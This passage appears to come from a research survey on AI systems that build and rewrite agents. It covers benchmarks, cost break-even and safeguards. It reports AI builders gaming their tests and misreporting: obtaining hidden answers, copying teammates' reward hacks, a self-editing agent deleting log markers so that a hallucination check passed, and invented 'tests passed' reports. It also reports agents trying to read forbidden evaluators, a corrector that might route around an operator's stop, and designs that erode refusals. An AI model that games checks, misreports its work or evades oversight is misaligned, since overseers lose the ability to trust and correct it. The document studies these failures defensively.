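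Subtle faults in the API caused similar problems. No builder noticed that long search results continued on a second page, even when the next-page marker appeared in a test. The API also reported timeouts for some bookings that had gone through. After one such timeout, an agent told the customer that the booking had failed and tried again. Builders that reported the timeouts to the client learned how to check whether a booking existed, and their agents handled the problem correctly.

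Most builders also left part of the allowed budget unspent. Their agents used between 38% and 76% of it on average, while the expert's used 96%. The builders tended to pick a cheap model from their own developer and then stop looking. Codex chose an OpenAI model in 96% of its builds. That may have been the right choice in some of them, but there is no way to tell without comparing models.

### One sentence of advice

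About 92% of the agents were a single model in a loop with tools, and none was a multi-agent system. In a separate experiment on telecom, Shi and colleagues added one line to the builder's instructions, advising it to sort customers' requests by purpose and to review the agent's tool calls. The score rose from 31% to 67%.

This is the most encouraging result in the benchmark, because it means the builder could already write a much better agent. It either did not come up with the better design or did not try a second one after the first ran. The result also suggests that an engineer who knows which designs suit a type of task can help by telling the builder in a sentence. But the people who gave the advice already knew what worked in telecom, the only domain for which Shi and colleagues report the experiment. The same advice might not help in banking, where the agents lacked the rules themselves.

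Builders may also reject good advice when it comes as code. Some inherited a starting program that already sorted requests by purpose. One called the sorting a defect, and every builder with a starting program replaced its agent and tools without first running the program to see how well it worked.

The best practical agents in the Meta-Agent Challenge were single loops with extra checks that their builders had worked out over many hours using real scores. This is compatible with the earlier result if a single loop is a good place to start and most builders stop there too early.

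### Newer builders and changing rules

Later models improve on some of this. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tested builders including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. The builder again turns company records into a support agent, but the company then changes its rules five times, and the builder must update the agent each time. Every finished agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, so score differences come from the builders' work.

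In the largest environment, a simulated airline with over 10,000 documents, Opus 5.5 led from the first build onward. Averaged over six builders, the share of tickets resolved ranged from 34% to 59%. The lowest share was for agents that searched an index of the original documents and faced changed rules, and the highest was for agents that looked up new rules in a graph of linked facts. These figures aren't comparable with those from hyper-τ-bench, which uses different tickets and rules. The test also had no human-built agent, so it can't show how far the builders are from a good engineer. A scripted program that already knew the rules resolved every ticket, so the tickets were solvable.

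Builders that read the documents and rewrote the rules as short, linked notes did better than those that left the agent to search the originals. The advantage was larger after a rule changed. Rewriting replaces the old rule, but a folder of originals usually still contains it. Agents that searched the originals scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones, while those with rewritten rules scored 3 to 7 points lower.

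Even an agent with every rule it needed failed four in ten of the airline's support tickets. Some agents acted before the customer had finished explaining. When customers gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message, the success rate fell by more than half, because many agents had already issued a refund or closed the case. A builder can fix this by making the agent ask for confirmation before it acts. But some of the remaining failures are due to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the builders couldn't replace.

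Missing rules caused a different failure. Devanathan and colleagues deleted the sentence that named the team responsible for exporting audit logs, so the agents should have left the field empty or asked a person. Agents from six of the seven builders instead sent every request for an audit log export to a team that appeared only in a retired note.

Updates also exposed weak testing. When an update to the rules limited the length of prompts, Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 retested their agents without the limit, and the agents then failed in use. Sonnet 5.5 tested with the limit and resolved nearly every ticket in that round. Each result in this benchmark comes from a single build, so the ranking of the builders is less certain than the explanations for individual results.

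### When earlier designs don't help the designer

The builders in Hyper-τ-bench hardly explored alternatives. A search like Meta Agent Search explores many, and El and colleagues tested whether it learns from them. They used the same pair of models as Hu and colleagues' original work, with GPT-4o designing agents for GPT-3.5. They ran the search three times on each of four datasets, with 30 rounds in each run.

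They varied only what the designer reads before it proposes a new agent. In the cumulative version, it reads all earlier designs and their scores, as Hu and colleagues intended. In the parallel version, it reads only seven hand-made designs, so it can't learn from its own attempts. In the evolutionary version, it reads the seven best designs so far. The table gives scores on held-out questions.

| Dataset | Best hand-made design | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
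|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (multilingual mathematics) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Showing the designer the full archive of its own work led to worse agents than showing it none of that work. Nearly three-quarters of the difference comes from MGSM, where scores varied a lot between runs, so the harm is uncertain. It is much clearer that the archive didn't help, even though the search is supposed to improve because of it. Using the full archive also costs more, because the prompt grows with every round.

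El and colleagues recommend the evolutionary version, which had the highest average on the questions used for the search (60.3, against 60.0 for the parallel version, the simplest method, which makes thirty independent attempts). On held-out questions, the parallel version scored higher than the evolutionary one. Neither difference means much with three runs, so the parallel version is as well supported as the evolutionary version.

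Lee and colleagues' later finding that full records greatly help a designer doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Their designer was much stronger and could open whichever run records it needed, while GPT-4o received only designs and scores, all in one prompt.

El and colleagues then asked whether different designs are good at different questions. If they were, a system could keep several and send each question to the most suitable one. They measured how alike two agents are by

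$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{questions both got right}}{\sqrt{\text{right by the first} \times \text{right by the second}}}$$

and found that many designs succeeded on largely the same questions. The measure exaggerates this for good agents. Two agents that are each right 75% of the time and make completely unrelated mistakes have a similarity of 0.75, while for two that are right 30% of the time, it is 0.30. El and colleagues acknowledge the bias and found similar trends with another measure. The fairest comparison is between the parallel and evolutionary versions, which were about equally accurate. The evolutionary designs were more alike, as one would expect when each new design starts from the same few winners.

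For about 95% of the questions, at least one of the 90 designs from the three runs gave the correct answer. Luck explains part of this, as it does with MAS-ZERO's perfect judge, because two of the four datasets are multiple choice.

### The break-even number

Designing an agent costs money once, and running it costs money every time. Suppose that an automatic design and a hand-made one are equally accurate. Let $D$ be the extra cost of the automatic design, $c_h$ the cost of each use of the hand-made agent and $c_a$ the cost of each use of the automatic one. After $n$ uses, the two cost the same when

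$$D + n\,c_a = n\,c_h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n^* = \frac{D}{c_h - c_a}$$

If the search costs $30 more and saves $0.002 per use, it pays for itself after 15,000 uses. If the automatic agent costs at least as much to run as the other, the search never pays for itself.

El and colleagues compared agents by cost per correct answer, because the automatically designed agents cost more per question than the hand-made ones and could pay off only by being more accurate. With the parallel version of the search, the automatically designed agents broke even at about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU. They never broke even on the other two datasets or with the other two versions of the search.

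To find the break-even number when accuracy differs, let $p_h$ and $p_a$ be the shares of questions that the two agents get right. The hand-made agent pays $c_h/p_h$ for each correct answer. The automatic one pays $(D + n\,c_a)/(n\,p_a)$, which falls as the design cost spreads over more uses. Setting the two equal gives

$$n^* = \frac{D}{\dfrac{p_a}{p_h}\,c_h - c_a}$$

Suppose the hand-made agent is right 60% of the time for $0.010 per question, and the automatic one 75% of the time for $0.0105. With a design cost of $30, the break-even point is again 15,000 questions, even though the automatic agent now costs more per question.

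This method quietly assumes that a correct answer is worth exactly what the hand-made agent pays for it, which here is under 2 cents. People usually run an agent because its answers are worth more than that. If a correct answer is worth $v$ and a wrong one does damage $w$, each use of the automatic agent gains $(v + w)(p_a - p_h)$ from better accuracy and loses $c_a - c_h$ in running costs. So

$$n^* = \frac{D}{(v + w)(p_a - p_h) - (c_a - c_h)}$$

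In the same example, with no damage from wrong answers, the break-even number depends strongly on $v$:

| Worth of a correct answer | Uses needed to repay $30 |
|---|---|
| 1.67 cents (the hand-made agent's cost per correct answer) | 15,000 |
| 10 cents | about 2,070 |
| $1 | about 200 |

El and colleagues' conclusion that automatic design rarely pays therefore applies to tasks where answers are cheap and a program can check them, so wrong ones do no harm. They say their analysis suits such tasks best. Mistakes about refunds or medical questions can do harm, so a few points of accuracy could repay the cost of the search within a day, and a builder that saves money but makes slightly more mistakes can be a bad bargain.

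Their calculation also treats the hand-made agents as free, which is reasonable for methods anyone can copy from a paper, but a company that needs its own scaffold has to pay someone to write it. If the engineer's time costs more than the search, $D$ is negative, and an automatic agent that is equally accurate and costs no more to run pays from the first use. An Opus 5 build in hyper-τ-bench cost $42, the price of very little engineering time. But those agents weren't accurate enough, and no plausible saving on design makes up for a bank's agent that fails nine times in ten.

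### Uncertain savings

The break-even number is only as reliable as the measured difference in accuracy. If the 60% and 75% in the example came from two separate samples of 200 questions, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. With the hand-made agent fixed at 60%, the break-even point for cost per correct answer would then be between about 8,600 and 60,000 uses. Testing both agents on the same questions or using more questions would narrow that range. The range is wider if builds vary as much as those in the Meta-Agent Challenge. If a company has to build three agents to get one good one, $D$ triples.

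An agent system that is cheap to design can still be expensive to run. In Context2Agent Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol spent about a fifth as much on each airline build as Opus 5.5. But Sol kept the original documents behind brief summaries, so its agents had to read nearly twice as much text per ticket and cost more than twice as much to run, which made it the more expensive builder over the whole test. Having the builder rewrite the documents as notes repaid its extra cost after roughly 80 tickets, far fewer than 15,000, because the notes more than halved the running cost of each ticket.

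MAS² never reuses a design, so the improvement on each question has to justify both the builders' calls and the extra agents' calls. On MATH, GPT-5-Mini alone already did well enough to leave little room for improvement.

Designs that people do reuse can also go out of date before they break even. At 100 tickets a day, 15,000 uses take five months. In that time, the company may change its refund rules or a new model may make half the scaffold unnecessary. Each update then adds to $D$, and the agent has to recover that cost before the next update.

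## Keeping the builders from gaming their tests

The break-even calculation assumes that a higher score means a better agent. But a builder can sometimes raise the score in a way the evaluator's designers did not intend, without making the agent better at its task. Researchers call this reward gaming or reward hacking. A company that trusted such a score would pay for a design that brought no improvement.

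### Why a search finds the flaws in its test

A builder can cheat without being told to. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that an agent told to maximise a score looks for actions that raise it. If tampering with the evaluator is easier than doing the task, tampering becomes a workable strategy and, in effect, part of the task.

A search can even exploit a flaw that the builder doesn't understand. Suppose that each new design has a 2% chance of exploiting some flaw in the evaluator, perhaps by accident, and that any design that does so gets the top score. The chance that a search over $n$ designs finds at least one of them is

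$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is 45% for 30 designs, the length of the original Meta Agent Search runs, and 87% for 100. The search then keeps the flawed design because it scored highest, and later designs build on it. With a flawed test, searching for longer can therefore make the winning score less trustworthy.

When agents repeatedly optimise a piece of code, the visible score often rises without any real gain. An earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026) found this in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, which uses programming contests. These figures include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate tricks.

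Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for similar problems in systems that design or rewrite agents. They had GPT-5.6 Luna read published runs and flag changes that compromised how a system was run, scored, selected or recorded. Luna flagged at least one such change in 84.6% of rounds for Meta Agent Search, 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 18.3% for AFlow. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, and it once gamed a check on its behaviour.

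These figures are not rates of cheating, because the definition ignores both what the designer intended and whether the change raised the score. Luna also wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits on a test set with known answers. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false flag. But the audit found that some changes flagged in the first ten rounds of the Darwin Gödel Machine were still present in the final agent, in some cases 80 or more rounds later. If such a change inflates the score, the error carries into every later comparison.

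A builder that controls its own evaluator can cheat most easily, because it can change the test instead of the system. Even an honest builder shouldn't control its evaluator, because its tests can miss the same rules that its agent misses, as happened in hyper-τ-bench. Giving the evaluator to someone else protects against both problems. The evaluator can still change over time. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves agents and evaluators together, but adopts a new evaluator only after checking it against an outside reference.

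### Cheating in the Meta-Agent Challenge

Lu and colleagues expected the builders in their benchmark to cheat and designed it accordingly. They kept the answers in a separate container that the builder could not open. The scoring service ran the test questions only when given a secret key, which they added to the builder's workspace after the deadline. All calls to models went through a proxy that enforced the limits. Afterwards, an auditing agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 checked each builder's code and logs for signs of cheating.

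Lu and colleagues report that the auditor flagged 5 of 117 attempts, or about 4%, in the ordinary runs. It may have missed others. Cheating did not raise the test score in any of the five. GPT-5.3-Codex had flagged attempts in mathematics, software repair and command-line work, and each scored lower than its two unflagged attempts in the same domain. Cheating may have used up time that the builder needed for its agent, or builders that were already failing may have been more likely to cheat.

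Not all the barriers held. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex obtained the answers to all 591 development questions in science. This didn't help on the final test because it used different questions.

To check the auditor, Lu and colleagues needed runs with plenty of cheating. The models almost always refused when asked directly to attack the benchmark, so the researchers set up eight runs in which the builder had no valid key for the model its agent was supposed to use. Seven of the eight broke the rules, and one still produced a valid agent. The auditing agent and a human annotator agreed on all eight.

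Lu and colleagues deliberately withheld something the task required, so seven in eight doesn't estimate how often builders cheat in normal work. The result does show that models that refuse to cheat when asked may still cheat when they can't complete the task honestly, which could easily happen by accident if a company forgets to supply a password. The perfect agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because with eight cases the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 63%, and an auditor that called every run a cheat would have been right seven times.

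### Separate owners for three decisions

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrias, a system that separates the builder from the evaluator by design. EvoTrias evolves programs by writing one, scoring it and using the results to write better ones, much as AFlow does with workflows. Every such system has to direct the search, propose candidates and judge them, and EvoTrias gives each of these decisions a separate owner.

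Control software directs the search. For each new attempt, it chooses an earlier program to start from, up to three others as inspiration, and notes on what helped or failed before. If the best score stops rising, it requests new approaches.

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, proposes the candidate. It receives the package chosen by the control software and can write the program in any way, but it can't browse the rest of the search history. A typical run begins with four different approaches and makes 50 attempts, four at a time.

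A private evaluator tests the program and returns only whether the program is valid, its score and some summary measurements. The control software reads the score from the evaluator's own file, so any score the coding agent reports can't influence the search.

The coding agent's prompt forbids it from reading the evaluator's code, and software outside the agent checks every tool call before it runs. In one logged run, the agent tried to open the code despite the instruction, and the software blocked it. Ai and colleagues found that all five systems they compared with EvoTrias left this code readable, and three directed their own components to read it.

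### What separating the decisions achieved

Ai and colleagues tested the split between directing and proposing by comparing EvoTrias with a version in which the coding agent also directed the search. Both versions used the same model and a private evaluator, and each ran three times per task. On Signal Processing, where the program has to remove noise from signals, EvoTrias scored 0.760 and the combined version scored 0.639. On Circle Packing, where the goal is to find the best arrangement of 26 circles in a square, the scores were 2.6340 and 2.6253, with little room left for improvement.

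The combined version narrowed its search too early. On Signal Processing, it developed only one of its four initial approaches, while the separated version continued with all four. It also wrote roughly 45 notes per run, mostly about attempts that barely changed the score. Its agent had to reread a growing history, so it used 19% more tokens on this task and 28% more on the other.

Neither version could read the evaluator, so this result reflects the quality of the search and does not show whether the design prevents cheating. It also compares a carefully designed search policy with the agent's own choices, so some of the gain may come from the policy itself. The size of the gap is uncertain too, because EvoTrias scored 0.733 on Signal Processing in the paper's main experiment, with the same model and number of attempts. Using that score would reduce the lead from 0.121 to 0.094.

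A second experiment tested the private evaluator. Ai and colleagues ran EvoTrias and an earlier system, CORAL, with the evaluator's code either hidden or readable. In the readable version, the prompts encouraged the agents to look at it. The evaluator used five fixed signals, and the researchers later tested the finished programs on new ones. The table gives the change in score that came with seeing the evaluator:

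| System | The evaluator's own signals | New signals of the same kinds | New kinds of signal and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL with one agent | +0.129 | +0.104 | +0.066 |
| CORAL with four agents | +0.081 | +0.040 | −0.020 |
| EvoTrias | +0.070 | +0.013 | −0.020 |
| Average | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

The official score improved by 0.093, but nine-tenths of that gain disappeared on new kinds of signal. CORAL with one agent kept about half of its gain from reading the evaluator, probably because the code also showed what a good filter should do. The two losses of 0.020 are small for an experiment with three runs per setting. On Circle Packing, access to the evaluator changed the score by less than 1%, because the arrangement being tested is the entire task and there are no new cases to fail on.

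### How far the lesson carries over to agent systems

Agent benchmarks resemble Signal Processing more than Circle Packing because a few hundred sample questions stand in for all the questions users might ask. A builder that can read the sample may tailor its prompts to it. A private evaluator should help with agent benchmarks for the same reason as in Signal Processing.

Agent systems are harder to isolate and judge than signal filters, which only transform numbers. A target system may search files, run commands and call other services during the test, so the evaluator has to be out of reach of both the builder and the system it builds. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early runs in which agents under evaluation had file access that let them reach the expected answers. The exploited runs all scored 100%, while clean ones scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The researchers discovered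 the exploit because those runs had passed a test case that was impossible to pass honestly.

The judge is also often a language model, because no simple program can tell whether a research report is good. Hiding such a judge doesn't make it accurate. In the same work, a judge tuned on 15 examples agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

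Strict secrecy also deprives the builder of useful information. EvoTrias gives its builder little more than a score, whereas Lee and colleagues' designer did far better with full records of past runs. A builder can have full records without compromising secrecy if the records come from practice tasks and a separate, private set of tasks is used to choose which design to keep.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², the closest test of this arrangement on agents. In AIDE², one agent repeatedly rewrites the code of a second agent, whose job is to improve programs. The second agent sees public scores while it works, but AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the rewritten agent's programs do better on private data. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

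The final agent matched or beat a strong human-built one on four outside benchmarks. On a separate set of tasks, its rate of reward hacking was 32%, compared with 55% for the starting agent and 39% for the human-built one. An agent that games nearly a third of its tasks still needs supervision, but the rate fell even though the selection rule did not explicitly reward honesty. This fits the idea that private scores favour honest methods, though Srikanth and colleagues did not run the same search with public scores for comparison.

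### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents in a team can copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade getting around the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

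Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Cheats that the record labelled as rejected still contained a method that worked, and most agents copied them too. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code (34%) cheated. That is far below the rate for accepted cheats but about five times the rate for agents working alone.

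The effect carried over to new problems, mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

The percentages depend heavily on the model and the task. Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest code could never pass, so agents should be less tempted to cheat in ordinary projects with sound tests.

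*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Hu, Lu and Clune) shows that cheating can also pass through plans, which is closer to how a generator influences its target system. The planner had learned to cheat during earlier training as a coder. When Llama-3.3-70B wrote code from its plans, Llama cheated on 16% of problems in a single attempt, and on 41% when both agents could revise their work after seeing test results. Llama never cheated with an honest planner. Claude Opus 5 followed the dishonest plans in less than 3% of cases.

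A cheating agent can also attract more work. Some coordinators in the study chose the cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same model, because its record of passed tests looked better. An implementer that picks models by their past scores could make the same mistake.

### A corrector inside the team

The corrector in MAS² would probably miss a gamed test because it starts only after a failure or overspending. A corrector like Lin and colleagues' Refiner, which reads the record of every run, is more likely to catch one. But Vaid's reviewer was excellent at spotting cheats, and its verdicts still did not stop the copying. How the system handles rejected work therefore matters as much as whether the corrector detects the cheating.

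A corrector should therefore remove a rejected design from the shared record and leave a short explanation of the problem. Vaid did not test removal, but this recommendation follows from the finding that agents copy what they can see. Removal is particularly important for builders with a long memory. The archive in Meta Agent Search lists every past design with its score, so a gamed design would appear there as a recommended example. MAS² has no such archive, but if a gamed run counted as a success during training, its blueprint could become a winning example for the generator.

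The timing of a warning also matters. When an honest agent warned its team about a cheat that had no label, 20% of the agents still cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A corrector that reviews designs only after they have received a good score is likely to be too late.

Correctors are also under pressure to cheat, because their job is to turn failures into passes. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues gave agents three programs from a cheating teammate. GPT-5.5 cheated in 0.8% of its first attempts, but in 14.5% of cases where its first attempt failed and it could revise the code in response to the error messages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 1.8% and 12.8%. A corrector that receives an error log and an instruction to make the system run is in much the same position.

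Separate verifiers reduced the number of cheats that reached the user, although even the strictest rejected some honest solutions. Most verifiers let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed its test. So a corrector should judge a design before seeing its score, and someone outside the team should make the final decision on whether to accept it.

### A procedure, and what it leaves uncovered

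Four safeguards cover most of these problems, and each has gaps that the others only partly fill.

1. Keep the evaluator private. Someone outside the builder team should write it and run it where neither the builders nor the target system can read or change it. Permissions should enforce this, because agents sometimes ignore instructions. A private evaluator can still measure the wrong thing. If it checks only whether a customer-service agent closes tickets, an agent that closes them without solving anything will do well.

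2. Test on fresh tasks. The builders can have full records on practice tasks, a second set should decide which design to keep, and a third should give the final score once. The last set should include new kinds of task, since new examples of the old kinds would have hidden much of the overfitting in EvoTrias's experiment. Fresh tasks don't help if they share a flaw with the old ones, such as a judge that prefers confident answers. They also cost money to write, and a set that people reuse stops being fresh.

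3. Limit the feedback from the private tasks. An overall score is usually enough to choose between designs, and a cap on submissions prevents the builders from learning much about the hidden tasks. Some information still gets out with every score, so a long search can slowly fit itself to them. Too little feedback also makes honest repair harder, which is why the practice records matter.

4. Have an outsider audit the winner. A person or a model from a different family should read its code, the logs of its construction and the earlier designs it descends from. An impossible test case is a cheap addition, because any system that passes it has almost certainly cheated. The audit should finish before anyone labels the design as accepted.

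Model auditors are useful for deciding which changes a person should read. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Shao, GPT-5.6 Luna found 74.9% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If 40 of 1,000 changes were tampering, Luna would at those rates flag about 30 of them, along with about 60 harmless changes. A human reviewer could then read 90 changes instead of 1,000, but would miss about ten cases of tampering. GPT-5.6 Sol would miss about five, but it would cost roughly 30 times as much and raise about 30 more false alarms.

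## Whether people can still control a system that agents design

Private tests and outside audits protect a design's score, but they don't ensure that people can control the finished system. Control requires that people can tell what the builder agents built, limit what the system may do, stop it or reverse its effects, and trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

### The opera house system under the four tests

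The MAS² search design has a planner, searcher, reader and answerer. It gives different results when it runs as the generator wrote it than when the corrector rewrites it partway through.

| Test | Fixed design | Design that the corrector rewrites mid-run |
|---|---|---|
| Tell what the builders built | One Python class, short enough to read before the run | Several versions, and the answer may rest on evidence that an earlier version collected |
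| Limit what it may do | A container can restrict the agents to searching and reading | The container still works, but the corrector can edit any limit in the workflow code |
| Stop or reverse it | End the program; it has only read web pages, so there is nothing to undo | The corrector has to stop too, and restoring the old code doesn't remove bad evidence |
| Trace a fault | Match the log to the code, then to the generator or the implementer | The log also has to record which version produced each line |

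The fixed design does well, but largely because its task is harmless. Ending the program wouldn't recover a refund that a customer-service agent had already paid. Readable code helps only if somebody reads it carefully. A reviewer could easily miss the rule that treats "insufficient" as "sufficient", even though it appears in the printed design.

MAS² also writes a new design for every question. If each review took five minutes, checking the designs for 1,000 questions a day would take 83 hours of work, or about ten full-time reviewers. AFlow produces one design for a whole domain, so people need to review it only once.

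Repairs during the run make even a careful review of the blueprint unreliable. In one printed example, the corrector removed both reviewing steps, so anyone who had read only the blueprint would have wrongly believed that a reviewer had checked the answer.

Stopping the system can also go wrong. Suppose an operator sees the reader opening unsuitable websites and blocks its browser. The program would treat the blocked browser as a broken tool, and in MAS² a failed tool starts the corrector, which tries to get the system running again and might work around the block. A reliable stop has to halt the builders as well as the target system and come from software that none of them can edit.

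### Whether safe behaviour survives the design

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a builder can weaken those refusals without changing the model's weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) started with a workflow that made a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and had AFlow improve it for 20 rounds on ordinary coding problems. They then gave the original and improved workflows requests for harmful software from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

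The improved workflow can return dangerous answers even though its design looks harmless. It writes three answers, and an ensemble step is meant to pick the best one. That step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request can be the most dangerous. In one case it picked code that communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a simulation.

Selection alone could explain a drop of this size. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time, independently on each attempt, and the ensemble never picks a refusal when it has an alternative, the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

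$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

That is close to the measured 5.6%, but the match may be a coincidence. The model ran at a low temperature, so three attempts at one request were probably much alike, and the workflow's prompts may have contributed to the drop. Adding the same ensemble by hand might have reduced refusals just as much. Shao and colleagues didn't test a hand-made ensemble, so their result shows that safety depends on the whole system but doesn't show that automated design is less safe than human design.

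Rosser and Foerster (2025) studied many more designs in *AgentBreeder*. Their builder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, starts from seven hand-made scaffolds and writes ten new ones per generation by changing one existing scaffold or combining two. The search groups similar scaffolds and derives new ones from the best in each group, which keeps the designs varied. Its three modes reward capability alone, capability and safety, or capability and unsafe answers. A language model judges the safety of each response to a set of adversarial prompts.

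The mode that rewards safety ran for 20 generations on each of three capability tests. The hand-made scaffolds scored at most 40.8 for safety and between 85.2 and 87.2 for helpfulness on ordinary questions.

| Capability test | Best hand-made scaffold's capability | Evolved scaffold's capability | Its safety | Its helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
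| GPQA, safest scaffold | 32.4 | 31.2 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| GPQA, best balance | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The abstract reports that safety improved by an average of 79.4% while capability was maintained or improved. The safety gain is relative to 40.8, the best safety score among the hand-made scaffolds. But the claim about capability is wrong for DROP, where the evolved scaffold scored 16 points below the best hand-made one. Safety roughly doubled in two of the three runs, so a builder can clearly improve safety if safety is part of its score.

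Scoring scaffolds on safety alone can reward them for refusing to answer. Rosser and Foerster found that some scaffolds, including the safest one for GPQA, scored well on safety by refusing any question outside their subject. They detected this from the helpfulness score and excluded such scaffolds when picking the best one.

Rosser and Foerster also conclude that unsafe scaffolds are easier to find than safe ones, but the evidence is weak. After ten generations of rewarding unsafe answers, the worst scaffold answered unsafely 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a plain step-by-step prompt, and each figure has a margin of error of 4.8 points. The measurements also vary between experiments. The hand-made Role Assignment scaffold was unsafe on 46.4% of prompts in this experiment, but in the defensive one it was safe on only 18.0%, which implies about 82% unsafe.

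When the search rewarded capability alone, safety improved slightly. This seems to contradict the AFlow result, but the two experiments used different models and kinds of harmful request, and Shao and colleagues tested only one finished workflow. Designing for capability can therefore reduce safety a lot or hardly affect it, and finding out which requires testing the finished system, not just the bare model.

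One safety test before release may not be enough if the system keeps learning. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent with a memory of past cases for 100 rounds and tested its safety every ten. Its safety was stable until round 60, then dropped sharply. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

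In another experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. With those lessons in its prompt, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the lessons only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. A similar instruction to AFlow's ensemble step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%. Neither instruction restored the original refusal rate.

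### Builders that edit themselves

The builders in MAS² change the target system but not themselves, whereas in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) the builder and the target system are the same program. The search starts with a simple coding agent that has a command line and a file editor. In each round, the search picks an earlier version of the agent. That version reviews the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it enters an archive, and later versions can build on it.

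After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best version solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench software tasks used for testing, up from 20.0%. The researchers monitored the code changes, but no person had to approve a change before the next round built on it.

They also report a case in which the system gamed a check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the agent, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running anything. In one example, it invented a report that all the tests had passed. To detect this, the agent's code wrote special markers in the log whenever a tool ran. A hidden function then searched the model's text for those markers, which would appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call.

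The researchers ran the search for 150 rounds, basing the score on this check. One version scored 1.67 out of 2 legitimately, through changes such as removing imitated tool calls from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. It had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the function had no markers to detect.

Hiding the checking function from the agents did help, because they gamed the check more often when they could read it. But the function relied on a log produced by the agent's own code, and a builder can still influence an evaluator if it can alter the evidence the evaluator uses. The archive did keep the offending edit, so the researchers could print the exact lines.

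The agent could rewrite most of its own code, but a fixed procedure still determined how it looked for improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

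One of the tasks was to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. After 100 rounds, the hyperagents reached 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for a hand-made reviewer. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine, with instructions that people had adapted to the task, reached 59%, which wasn't statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' result.

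There is better evidence that the meta agents themselves improved. The researchers moved them to a new task, grading olympiad mathematics, and let them write new task agents for 50 rounds without changing further themselves. The best graders they wrote reached about 62% accuracy. The typical result with the original meta agent was zero, and transferring only the evolved task agents gave 10%. So the hyperagents had learned general ways to improve agents, such as keeping records of which changes worked. A flaw in the meta agent would presumably carry over to new tasks too.

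| Part | MAS² in use | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent or team that does the task | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| The builder's own code | Fixed | Editable, except the procedure that proposes improvements | Editable |
| The rule that picks a past version to build on | None, because it keeps no archive | Fixed | Fixed, except in one trial |
| The evaluator and its tasks | None during use | Fixed | Fixed |
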